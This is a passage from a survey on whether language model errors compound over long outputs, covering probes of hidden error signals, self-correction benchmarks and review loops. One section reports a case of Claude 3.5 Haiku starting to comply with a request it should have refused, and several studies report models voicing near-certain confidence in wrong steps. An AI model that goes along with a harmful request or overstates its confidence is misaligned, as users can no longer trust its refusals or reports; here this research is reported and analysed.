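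$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

whether or not errors are independent. Like the chance that an output is still running, this product falls exponentially if $e_t$ stays constant but levels off at one half if $e_t$ shrinks like $1/(t+1)^2$.

LeCun's argument also assumes that a model can't undo an error. If a reader accepts an answer that corrects itself, the "five" in the toy model's "five no four" is not fatal. Counting only fatal errors in $e$ would avoid this assumption, but $e$ would then be lower than the rate at which models write something wrong, and it could be far lower.

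Fridman asked whether the model might be drawn toward the truth, since truth is presumably common in the training data. LeCun said no, arguing that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the remaining prompts are too numerous to cover. This is a reason to expect mistakes on unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't explain why the chance of success should fall exponentially with the length of the answer.

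### If only a few tokens carry the risk

Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the "of" in "as a matter of fact". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore divide tokens into two groups. Key tokens depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, as in a factual claim or a logical "not". The others follow from grammar and the nearby text. With $k$ key tokens, the formula becomes

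$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose a 1,000-token answer has five key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are never wrong. The answer is correct with probability $0.99^5$, or about 95%.

This result depends heavily on both assumptions. If the other 995 tokens each had an error rate of 0.1%, the probability would fall to about 35%. The result also requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share held at every length, reliability would still fall exponentially, though more slowly.

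They suggest instead that even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. If the number of key tokens, $k$, stops growing, so does the risk from them. If $k$ grows with the logarithm of the length, reliability falls as a power of the length, which is much slower than exponential decline. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one test.

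### If the model can recover

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected in 2023 that models reasoning step by step sometimes write a wrong answer and then correct it. Arbuzov and colleagues note that in such cases the probability of error falls as the text gets longer, which is impossible under LeCun's formula. This shows that errors don't always accumulate, though a model could correct some errors while others accumulate.

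Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a blog post from Stanford, proposes a way to settle the matter. The output is either on track or off track at each step, and it can move in both directions. If $e$ is the chance of going off track, $r$ is the chance of returning, and $q_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ tokens, then

$$q_{t+1} = (1-e)\,q_t + r\,(1-q_t)$$

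In the long run, the share of time the output is on track is $r/(e+r)$, where $e$ is the error rate and $r$ is the repair rate. With an error rate of 0.01, the output is on track about 91% of the time if the repair rate is 0.1, but only about 9% if it is 0.001. This long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so doubling the repair rate helps as much as halving the error rate.

The table compares the models, with a 1% error rate throughout and no errors on tokens that aren't key.

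| Tokens | LeCun's formula | 9% of tokens are key | Five key tokens | Repair rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 95% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 40% | 95% | 91% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.01% | 95% | 91% |

The last column gives the chance that the output is on track at the end, even if it went wrong earlier. Over 1,000 tokens, such a model would make about nine errors and typically take ten tokens to recover from each. That may be fine for someone who needs only the final answer, but a reader who relies on every sentence would want fewer errors.

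Miranda's post contains no measurements. Miranda proposes comparing both formulas with real success rates at different lengths, particularly for models paired with a verifier that can reject a bad step and have the model try again. If the recoverable model fits better, LeCun's algebra is still valid but describes a system that people don't run.

### A proof that errors compound

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, reaches a conclusion close to LeCun's without assuming that errors are independent. The proof uses a measure of distance between the output and a reference answer, and an output is acceptable if its distance stays within a set tolerance. The measure can ignore differences in wording, so a paraphrase need not count as an error. If every step has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of an unacceptable error, an output of $L$ tokens is acceptable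 with probability at most

$$\gamma(L)\,e^{-\epsilon L}$$

The factor $\gamma(L)$ is at most 1 and gets smaller as earlier errors make later ones more likely. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 100 tokens, the limit is at most 37%, much as in LeCun's calculation.

The proof assumes monotonicity, meaning that adding tokens never brings the output closer to the reference answer. Under this assumption, if "five" is too far from "four" to be acceptable, so is "five no four". The theorem therefore can't count against Gwern's objection, because it assumes from the start that self-correction is impossible. It also requires $\epsilon$ to stay above a fixed minimum, which is not the case in the key-token model.

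Majumdar also considers a perfect checker that replaces a faulty prefix with a sound one, and proves that $\gamma(L)$ falls less with this checker. Such checking should work better for code than for poetry, because software can often detect a missing bracket immediately, while a line's contribution to a poem may depend on lines that haven't been written yet.

### Generating from flawed prefixes

Researchers have long had a reason to expect one error to lead to another. During ordinary training, a model predicts each token from preceding text that people wrote. When it generates text, it continues its own output, which may contain mistakes unlike anything in the training data. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Arbuzov and colleagues trace the formal statement of the problem to a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and colleagues.

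Training text includes human errors and corrections, and later training can reward a model for recovering from errors, so exposure bias doesn't determine how much an early error affects the text that follows. Measuring this effect requires separating the harm the error does from the difficulty of the question that caused it.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked models about their own false claims in a new conversation. They wrote 500 yes-or-no questions in each of three areas: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. They tested GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT.

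GPT-4 and ChatGPT both began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before writing any reasoning. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.87%. These scores partly reflect the test's design. Every question in an area had the same correct answer, so a model that leaned towards the other answer would do very badly.

Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, it went on to justify that answer. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. When asked separately in this way, GPT-4 recognized 87% of the false claims in its explanations and ChatGPT recognized 67%. The models therefore made many of these claims because of the answer they had already given, not because they lacked the knowledge to reject them.

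Asking the models to think step by step reduced error rates to at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights, and eliminated errors on senators. The models now reasoned before answering instead of guessing and then justifying the guess. But a mistake within the reasoning could still lead to others. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 got a question wrong under these instructions, its output contained a claim that it could recognize as false when shown the claim separately. Raising the temperature made little difference.

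### False claims in larger models

These models are now old, and larger ones make fewer errors to begin with. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined long factual answers from open models of different sizes. The table shows how often Qwen3 models' claims lacked support on the LongFact++ test. The figures for the end of the answer are calculated from the reported increase over its length.

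| Model | Start of answer | End of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 28% |

The error rate rises over the course of an answer, and proportionally it rises most in the largest model. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but the largest model still made the fewest errors at both the start and the end of an answer. The error rate may rise simply because a model gives the best-known facts first and then moves on to obscure ones.

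Chakrabarti also compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to lack support after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model still made fewer errors in both cases. Its error rate was 29% after a supported claim, compared with 74% for the smaller model, and roughly 50% after an unsupported claim, compared with roughly 80%.

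To test whether one error causes the next, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the token probabilities between one unsupported claim and the next. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims, depending on the model. That supports the idea that errors spread, although some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model's knowledge.

### Long tasks and self-conditioning

The clearest evidence comes from a task that requires almost no knowledge. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

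Sinha and colleagues first rearrange LeCun's formula. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and errors are permanent, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing one of about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point thus lets the model handle tasks ten times as long, so the formula LeCun used to argue that language models are doomed can also explain rapid progress.

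The models' error rates weren't constant, though. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns it had a more than 50% chance of having made a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than the model's rate at the start.

The growing length of the text could have caused the decline, so the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error didn't automatically count again.

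Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. When the history contained no errors, increasing model size largely prevented accuracy from falling over many turns. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

Reasoning had a much greater effect. With their reasoning phase turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every previous answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards may have made these models less likely to continue an existing pattern. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models treat each turn independently. For models without a reasoning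 phase, showing them only the most recent turns reduced the effect of earlier errors.

The researchers then gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open models, couldn't handle more than six words, while reasoning models did far better.

| Reasoning model | Steps in one response |
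|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Adding numbers is much simpler than most real work, where a model may have many possible actions and more than one good plan. Sinha and colleagues also read records of agents' failures on three tests closer to real work. They judged that about 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. For example, one agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages depend on how they interpreted each case.

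### Do agents have a half-life?

Researchers who test agents on realistic tasks usually measure a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that this length is like the half-life of a radioactive atom. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success rate halves each time the task grows by this length. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks, and would reach 80% only on tasks of about 19 minutes.

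Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts that the failure rate, or hazard rate, probably falls during a task. This followed an analysis by a researcher named Hamilton, who used a more flexible formula:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $s$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa$ is 1 and falls with time if $\kappa$ is below 1. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Hamilton found $\kappa$ values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for agents or people who succeed on half of one-hour tasks.

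| $\kappa$ | 7.5-minute task | 1-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 73% | 50% | 22% |

A falling failure rate doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that errors lead to more errors. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that comparing different tasks can't show what happens within one. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 10% per step and the other half 1%. Across all tasks, the failure rate starts at 5.5%. As length increases, the agent fails nearly all the difficult tasks, so most of the remaining successes are on easy ones and the apparent rate falls towards 1%, even though the rate for each kind of task stays the same.

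Agents may fail more on longer tasks for some reason other than accumulating errors. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on a task of $t$ hours with probability $1/(1+t)$. This formula gives 11% for an eight-hour task and does not assume that errors accumulate.

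### Long tasks in 2026

By late 2026, agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models write long proofs that pass a computer check. If every error were permanent, a run of 100,000 tokens would need an error rate of about one in a million per token to succeed 90% of the time.

*Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) suggests that leading companies have simply reduced the error rate through more data, computing power and training, until models can work for longer than users need. In 2022, a person had to supervise almost every step, whereas long agent runs are now routine. Miranda presents this explanation as a hypothesis with circumstantial evidence. A higher repair rate would produce the same improvement, and the success of reasoning models suggests that it has contributed.

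Language models correct some of their errors with the help of external tools. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and edit the file. The wrong tokens stay in the agent's prefix, but the wrong line no longer appears in the program. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so a model can fail many times and still produce a correct one. These successes are evidence against LeCun's claim that the problem needs a major redesign, unless adding tools and checks counts as one. They don't show how often the model makes mistakes on its own.

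GPT-5's result on the addition task is better evidence about the generator, because the model received no feedback until it had finished. Getting the correct total 80% of the time after 2,176 steps implies roughly one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. The test scored only the total, so the model may have made more errors and fixed them while reasoning.

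## What a model registers about its own errors while writing

The text of an answer shows which errors a model corrects in writing, but not whether the network held any information about the errors it left uncorrected.

Suppose the toy model has just answered "five" to "two times two is". The network's internal values may differ from what they would have been after "four" in a way that indicates the answer is probably wrong. That information may not affect the next token, or it might only raise the probability of "no" to 0.25, in which case the model will usually end its answer without a correction. Containing information about an error, using that information, and visibly correcting the error are therefore separate things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

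### How a probe reads hidden states

As a transformer processes text, each layer computes a hidden state for each token, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. To look for information about errors, researchers have a model attempt many problems, record a hidden state from each attempt, and label the attempt right or wrong. They then fit a probe, usually of this form:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

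Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on one set of problems and test the probe on another. They usually report its AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

A high AUROC shows that the hidden state contains information that predicts errors. As with the probes of remaining length, it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

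A probe that predicts errors may have learned only to recognize hard problems, since models fail more often on them. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a program will pass its tests before the model has written any of it. No error exists at that point, so these probes can only be detecting that the model is likely to fail at the task. Across the 444 programming tasks, prompt length alone predicted success better than chance. The paper therefore also reports probes fitted after removing the part of each hidden-state value that prompt length could explain.

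### How well probes predict errors

Results vary widely with the task and the model. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, probed Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt. When confident, their probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model would decline to answer. But probes for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions did little better than chance. Ashok and May suggest this is because a probe can't find information the model doesn't contain.

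Probes do better on mathematics once the model has started writing. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tested two 8-billion-parameter models on competition problems, and probing reached an AUROC of 0.84 after only four reasoning tokens. Some of that score came from recognizing hard problems, since the AUROC was 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones. Solutions were also limited to 512 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which ones would exceed the limit.

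A model may reach several intermediate answers during longer reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's hidden states predicted whether the next intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. The prediction was best just before the answer appeared.

The highest scores come from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026). Their probe read the hidden state at the end of each solution and reached an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B. Across five models, scores on new problems ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. When asked how confident it was, Qwen2.5-3B gave its wrong solutions an average of 4.55 out of 5 and its correct ones 4.87.

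Yuan and colleagues also compared the probe with a classifier that counted words in the first reasoning step. The probe scored 0.79 and the classifier 0.59. The researchers conclude that the model conceals an awareness of its errors, but counting words is a weak way to analyze text, and a better classifier might find more signs of error in the same step.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) supports this objection. It studied Ouro, a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. A probe trained to predict errors from the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, scored 0.76. A word-based classifier scored 0.64, but a language model trained to judge the same text did about as well as the probe. Much of the information was therefore in the text. The hidden states still helped distinguish right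 from wrong answers to the same question, which the question's difficulty can't explain.

### Whether the model uses the information

To find out whether information matters to a model, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of turning their probe's signal into better answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Shift the hidden states away from the "error" direction while the model writes | At best, 4 points more accurate; the strongest shift cost the 3B model 6 points |
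| Write 12 solutions and keep the one the probe prefers | 62% correct for the 3B model, compared with 75% for a majority vote |
| Ask for a revision when the probe predicts an error | No gain; revising every answer cost 3 points |
| Blend in hidden states from a correct solution | With an even blend, the 3B model got nothing right |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The experiments support "not causal" less well than "diagnostic", because blending in hidden states from another solution can disrupt the computation for reasons unrelated to errors. One result is also evidence against "not causal". On a set of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved only some of the time, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, although the number of such problems was small.

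In the Google DeepMind study *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) did find that a model uses information about its own errors. They had Gemma 3 27B answer more than 7,000 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent but missed most of its errors.

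The researchers probed the hidden state at the line break right after the answer. In this kind of transformer, a hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the later request to check the answer could not affect it. Among the wrong answers, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.96 which ones Gemma would reject. The best prediction from the model's visible behavior, such as its stated confidence, scored 0.72.

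Kumaran and colleagues then scrambled the network's representation of the answer, which almost eliminated its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state in one layer, at only the line break, recovered about 74% of that ability. A probe could read the same information at some other positions, but restoring it there had no effect. So a probe can show that information is present at a token, but not whether the network uses it there.

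Deleting the line break's hidden state alone did no harm, because the last token of the answer contained much of the same information. The signal was also much better at predicting whether Gemma would reject an answer than whether it could fix it. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, a probe predicted whether the new one would be right with an AUROC of only 0.61. Gemma was also asked to make these judgments, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have used the information if left to continue writing.

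Software can also use a probe to trigger a correction when the model doesn't correct itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) describes probes that detected errors in three-digit addition with over 90% accuracy. Probes could often recover the correct sum from the hidden states even when the model wrote a wrong one. Software then prompted the model to redo only the steps that the probe flagged, which improved accuracy and changed few correct steps. Retrying worked here, unlike in Yuan and colleagues' tests, perhaps because a single addition is easier to locate and redo than a flawed line of reasoning.

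### What models report about themselves

If a network holds information about an error, the model might be able to report it. Theron (2026) tested this in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* by having four open models, with 7 to 15 billion parameters, state their confidence after every step of a mathematics solution. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the correct solutions, located the first error in each failed attempt.

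The models' average confidence in the step containing the first error was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Confidence that the solution was still on track fell by at least ten points at 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and at no more than 1.6% of any other model's errors. Stated confidence detected errors with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56. Yuan and colleagues' probe scored 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the same models, but it judged whole solutions, not single steps.

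Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the faulty step with 10% and let the model continue. Models reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often, depending on the model, than when the replacement was 95%. The same change after a correct step lowered the success rate by up to 22.8 points, because the models abandoned sound reasoning. The models could respond to low stated confidence, but they didn't produce it at the right steps.

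Other researchers study introspection more directly by altering a model's hidden states and asking the model about the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to Claude models' hidden states. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favorable settings. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar ability in other models that is hidden by default and improves greatly with suitable prompts. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports such a change and where in the text it says the change occurred.

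Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if the report depends on that state directly, not through the model's own output. Finding a mistake by rereading an answer doesn't meet this standard. But rereading is good enough for someone who just wants a correct answer, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how often models can catch errors.

Anthropic has also looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words but hasn't written. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "ERROR" appeared among these concepts when Claude read code with a bug nobody had pointed out. The fuller paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports that "BUT" appeared internally when the researchers inserted words that went against Claude's preferences into its response.

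Claude does use some of these representations. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", Claude said that the animal that spins webs has 6 legs instead of 8. But that experiment concerned a fact, so it doesn't show that an internal "ERROR" leads Claude to fix a bug, especially in code it is still writing.

### A correction that waited for the end of the sentence

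Information about a mistake may compete with other influences on the next token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply with a request it should have refused. The researchers examined the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. The model had registered that it should refuse, but features that favor correct grammar and consistency kept the answer going to the end of the sentence. The model then began a new sentence with "However" and refused.

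This is one case study, and it concerns a refusal rather than a factual error. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, even for short prompts. But the delay is plausible because models learn from text in which writers usually finish a sentence before they retract it.

### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has that knowledge and doesn't apply it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tries to separate these explanations by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own turn. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the software inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's turn, which the model then continues.

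In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user but doesn't correct the answer that appears to be its own, and then ends its turn. The toy model similarly outputs "five" and then the end token.

Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of its success that a model loses when the error is in its own turn:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

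On one test, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own turn. That relative drop is a blind spot of 97%. Tsui sets the blind spot to zero if a model never reaches the right answer with the error in the user's message.

Tsui tested 14 open models without a reasoning phase on three sets of errors. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 added to the solution. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models made while solving them. The table shows how often, on average, the models reached the correct answer.

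| Test | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%. Models differed widely, even on the trivial questions, where Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Two closed models that allowed the experiment also had blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

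The word "Wait", which can also lengthen a reasoning phase, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% when added after the error. The models were therefore already able to correct many of the errors they had missed. But every answer in this benchmark is wrong, so adding "Wait" had little chance to do harm. In ordinary use, it would also follow correct answers, and Theron's results suggest that a model might then replace some of them.

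Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common sets of training examples for chat models, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on", and 95% of examples contained at most one. In OpenThoughts3, a set of solutions written by a reasoning model, the typical example contained 170 such words, though those solutions are probably much longer, which would account for some of the gap. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and training on correction examples shrank the blind spot of an ordinary chat model.

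The comparison isn't perfectly even, because a user who states an answer implicitly invites a response to it, while a model that has just answered a question has no such invitation. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the error's place in the conversation, and doesn't claim that models recognize which text they wrote.

### Steering a model toward correction

To test whether the network's representation of whose turn an error is in affects correction, Tsui recorded hidden states at the error's last token, both when the error was in the user's turn and when it was in the model's. The average difference between the two gives a direction in the space of hidden states. Tsui then put errors in the model's turn and, without changing the text, shifted the hidden state at one layer along this direction, towards the values it would have had if the user had written the error.

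On GSM8K-SC, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 1.9% to 25.8%. A shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 1.9%, and a shift in the opposite direction lowered it to zero. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 19.0% to 31.4%. The direction Tsui computed from these problems also worked on PRM800K-SC, but on the trivial questions it helped Qwen no more than a random shift.

Unlike a probe, this experiment shows that something inside the network affects whether a correction appears. It identifies a representation of who is speaking, not of the error. This explains only part of the blind spot, since Llama's 25.8% is still far below the 65.2% it reached when the user's message contained the error. "Wait" barely moved the hidden state along this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

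### Errors the models really made

The 64.5% figure is for errors that Tsui inserted. For a more natural test, Tsui collected errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test.

Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many of their errors the models had the knowledge to catch. The formula isn't useful here because the models had, by definition, missed all of these errors in their own turn. The figure is low partly because the collection consists of the models' own mistakes. A model tends to make mistakes on problems that are too hard for it, and it can't correct those mistakes no matter where they appear. Results can be very different with larger models and simpler claims. GPT-4, for example, recognized 87% of the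 false claims in its own explanations.

For these small models, moving an error out of the model's own turn solves only a small part of the problem. Most of the remaining errors may have been too hard for them, although the test doesn't rule out that a better prompt would have helped.

### Errors inserted partway through a solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a similar method. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A second model then altered something in it, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it, without being told to look for errors.

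| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, altered | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

R1, DeepSeek's large reasoning model, recovered almost completely. The two largest chat models recovered in roughly half the cases, sometimes with a remark such as "Let's correct this and recalculate". Silver and colleagues conclude that models without special training can correct themselves more often than earlier research suggested.

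QwQ, the other reasoning model, relied on the solution being in a familiar style. When it continued a solution that another model had started, its success rate on GSM8K fell from 66.4% to 24.0%, while R1's hardly changed.

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. Both found very low recovery rates for most small models. Both also tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which scored 27.5% and 58.0% on Tsui's GSM8K-SC when the error was in the model's own turn. One of these scores is lower than Silver and colleagues' figure for the same model, and the other is higher. Tsui stresses how much better models do when a user makes the error, whereas Silver and colleagues stress that models recover at all. Silver and colleagues' results also look better because they include R1, while Tsui's average leaves out reasoning models.

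The designs also differ in ways that could matter. A model can easily stop after "The answer is 3", but it has to continue a solution that breaks off after 100 tokens, which leaves room for a correction. Changing 1.5 to 15 may also contradict a number in the question. A model that goes back to the question for its next calculation can then reach the right answer without registering the error. Silver and colleagues counted such silent recoveries as self-correction because they graded only the final answer. They also couldn't confirm that every company hosting the models treated the altered text as part of the model's own turn.

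The inserted errors in both studies may be unusually easy to catch. A model's own mistake is normally a token to which it gave a fairly high probability, while an inserted one may be a token it would almost never have chosen. Lindsey found that Claude models can sometimes detect such mismatches. When the researchers put an out-of-place word into Claude's response, Claude later called it an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if they had also added the matching concept to its earlier hidden states. Silver and colleagues propose a more realistic test that inserts wrong tokens to which the model gave a high probability, but they couldn't run it because the services they used didn't provide token probabilities.

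## Asking a model to review its finished answer

A model that missed an error while writing may still find it when reviewing the finished answer. The user or the software can send the answer back with a request to check it, and the model then writes a replacement. If the model gets no outside information, such as a test result, the review is a form of intrinsic self-correction.

### Answer, critique, revise

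*Self-Refine*, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), describes a widely copied version of the procedure. The same model writes the answer, the feedback and the revision:

```
answer = generate(question)

repeat up to 4 times:
    feedback = generate(question, answer, request for feedback)

    if feedback contains the stop signal:      # <== REVIEW'S STOPPING TEST
        leave the loop

    answer = generate(question, all earlier answers and feedback)

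return answer
```

In one example, a model first writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then writes feedback that the program is slow and could use the formula n(n+1)/2, and revises the program to use it.

The model produces the stop signal, so the loop ends too early if the model marks a wrong answer as correct. The loop can also continue past a correct answer, and may replace it, if the model marks that answer as wrong.

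Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | First answer | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses (preference score) | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making programs faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Review helped greatly with style and with meeting lists of requirements, but hardly at all with mathematics. When ChatGPT reviewed its mathematics answers, its feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although only about 75% of the answers were right. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose to more than 5 points.

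*Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), applies a similar loop to whole attempts at a task. An evaluator scores each attempt. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the software adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues reported a gain of 20 percentage points. The evaluator compared each answer with the reference answer, so the model retried only the questions it had got wrong. A user who doesn't already have the answers couldn't limit retries in this way.

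### Review without the correct answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much of the reported gain depended on access to the correct answers. They used several tests, including CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In one condition, the software stopped the review as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

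| Model and test | First answer | Review with labels | One review without labels | Two reviews without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
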